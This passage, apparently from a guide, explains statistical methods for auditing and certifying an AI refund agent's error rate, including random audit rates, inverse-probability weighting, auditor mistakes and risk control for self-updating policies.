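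Brantley and colleagues use one of Helmbold's methods to decide when their system should ask even though it expects agreement. It asks with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of cases checked so far and m is the number of mistakes. With no mistakes, the probability is 10% after 100 checks and 5% after 400. Three mistakes in those 400 would bring it back to 10%. Reducing the rate of checks saves effort if the right answers never change, but the shop's mix of requests and its customers' behaviour do change, so the owner shouldn't let the rate fall towards zero.

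### Random audits at a known rate

The simplest remedy is for a program to pick a fixed share of the agent's refunds at random and send them to the owner to audit. Because the selection doesn't depend on the request or its outcome, the audited refunds are a fair sample of all the refunds the agent handles. The owner can then apply any of the earlier tests to the audited refunds alone.

Audits are cheap, but they take a long time to produce evidence. At a rate of 5%, 59 checked cases take about 1,180 uses.

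| Share audited | Uses for 59 checks (5% tolerance) | Uses for 299 checks (1% tolerance) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 (9 days) | 299 (6 weeks) |
| 20% | 295 (6 weeks) | 1,495 (7 months) |
| 10% | 590 (3 months) | 2,990 (15 months) |
| 5% | 1,180 (6 months) | 5,980 (2½ years) |

Meanwhile the unaudited mistakes cost money. If the rule fails in 5% of cases and the owner audits 5% of refunds, the owner finds the first failure after 400 uses on average, by which time the agent has made about 20 mistakes. A low audit rate is therefore a poor substitute for the original trials and is better suited to monitoring a rule that has already passed them.

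The owner estimates the total number of wrong refunds by counting each audited failure as 1/r failures. At a 5% audit rate, two failures in 59 audits stand for about 40 in the 1,180 uses, or 3.4%. Like the importance weights for a changed case mix, this *inverse-probability weighting* can also correct for uneven sampling. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds, 200 of them for gift orders, and the owner audits 20% of the gift refunds (40) and 2.5% of the rest (20). If the audits find four wrong gift refunds and no other failures, the estimate is 4 × 5 = 20 wrong refunds, or 2%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 4 in 60, or 6.7%.

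But uneven audit rates weaken a certificate. With 60 clean audits at a uniform rate, the bound on the overall failure rate is 4.9%. With the uneven rates it is about 11%, because only 20 audits cover the ordinary orders that make up 80% of refunds. One wrong ordinary refund would also add 40 to the estimated total. A sensible compromise is to keep a uniform audit for the certificate and run extra checks on suspicious kinds of request separately.

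The program has to record each refund's chance of selection before anyone knows the outcome, and the owner has to follow up every selected case. If three of 59 audits are never finished, perhaps because the customer doesn't reply, leaving them out could hide dishonest claims. Counting all three as failures raises the bound from 5% to 12.6%, so the owner has good reason to pursue them.

If the agent can pass difficult requests on, the owner should also calculate its failure rate using only the requests it handled itself. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) defines the error rate this way for systems that may decline to answer, and gives an upper bound that remains valid however often someone checks it. Six wrong refunds in 600 requests may look like a 1% failure rate, but if the agent handled only 200 of those requests, the rate is 3%.

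### When the auditor is wrong

In an audited case, the chance of finding a mistake is the chance that the owner recognises it, rather than the small chance that it comes to light by itself. If the owner's chance of recognising a mistake is 80%, the bound from 59 clean audits is 6.2%, as in the earlier table. The owner can measure this chance with planted errors, as before release.

The owner can also mark a correct refund as wrong. These false alarms make a rule look worse than it is, so they don't cause false certification, but they can make certification nearly impossible. If the owner wrongly objects to 1% of correct refunds, a flawless rule has only a 5% chance of passing 299 audits without an objection. A second look at each apparent failure would remove most false alarms. However, an owner who re-examines only the failures and is keen to stop checking may start to excuse real failures.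 The owner can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand what counts as a wrong refund and by re-examining some of the apparent successes too.

A record that leaves out the type of each failure can also mislead, but only once something has failed. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the car's safety monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then fails once. An assessor who considers the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain the earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. Under weaker starting beliefs, no number of successes is enough. The type matters this much because the failure may be of a type the assessor had thought almost impossible.

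When the types are missing, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest. Their model assumes that each success or failure is recorded correctly, and they leave wrong labels and unseen failures to future work.

### When a rule produces its own data

Audits become harder to interpret if the agent keeps changing the rule in response to them. Each version then determines which cases the next version can learn from. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to choose a new version under these conditions.

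Their method first estimates how much harm each candidate version would do by reweighting the losses from earlier versions. If one unchanging version collected all the data, the weights are inverse-probability weights, scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the old rule approved a random tenth of gift orders and sent the rest to the owner, while a new rule would approve them all. Each recorded approval of a gift order is then ten times as likely under the new rule, and its weight rises in proportion. If the versions changed during data collection, the exact weights depend on every possible sequence of the cases. There are too many sequences to compute, so Guo and colleagues use an approximation.

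Next, the method adds a safety margin to every estimate. The margin covers the largest underestimate likely to occur among all the candidates, so the protection still holds when the most attractive one is chosen afterwards. A candidate can be used only if its estimate plus the margin is within the tolerance. If none qualifies, the system falls back on a version already known to be safe, which for the shop would mean sending every refund to the owner.

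In a breast cancer diagnosis task, a variant of the method that controls only the average risk kept the rate of missed cancers below its limit from the start, while methods with simpler weights needed more data to do so. The full method stayed within its limits in that task, in a stock-picking task and in a question-answering task. But the question-answering task used a sequence of versions fixed in advance, so it did not test what happens when a system shapes its own data.

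The guarantee is also weaker than the exact binomial test's, because it holds only in the limit as the data grow, and the paper gives no sufficient sample size. Every action must keep some chance of being chosen, and the loss from each action the system took must be observed. A shop that used the method would still have to audit refunds to find out which were wrong.
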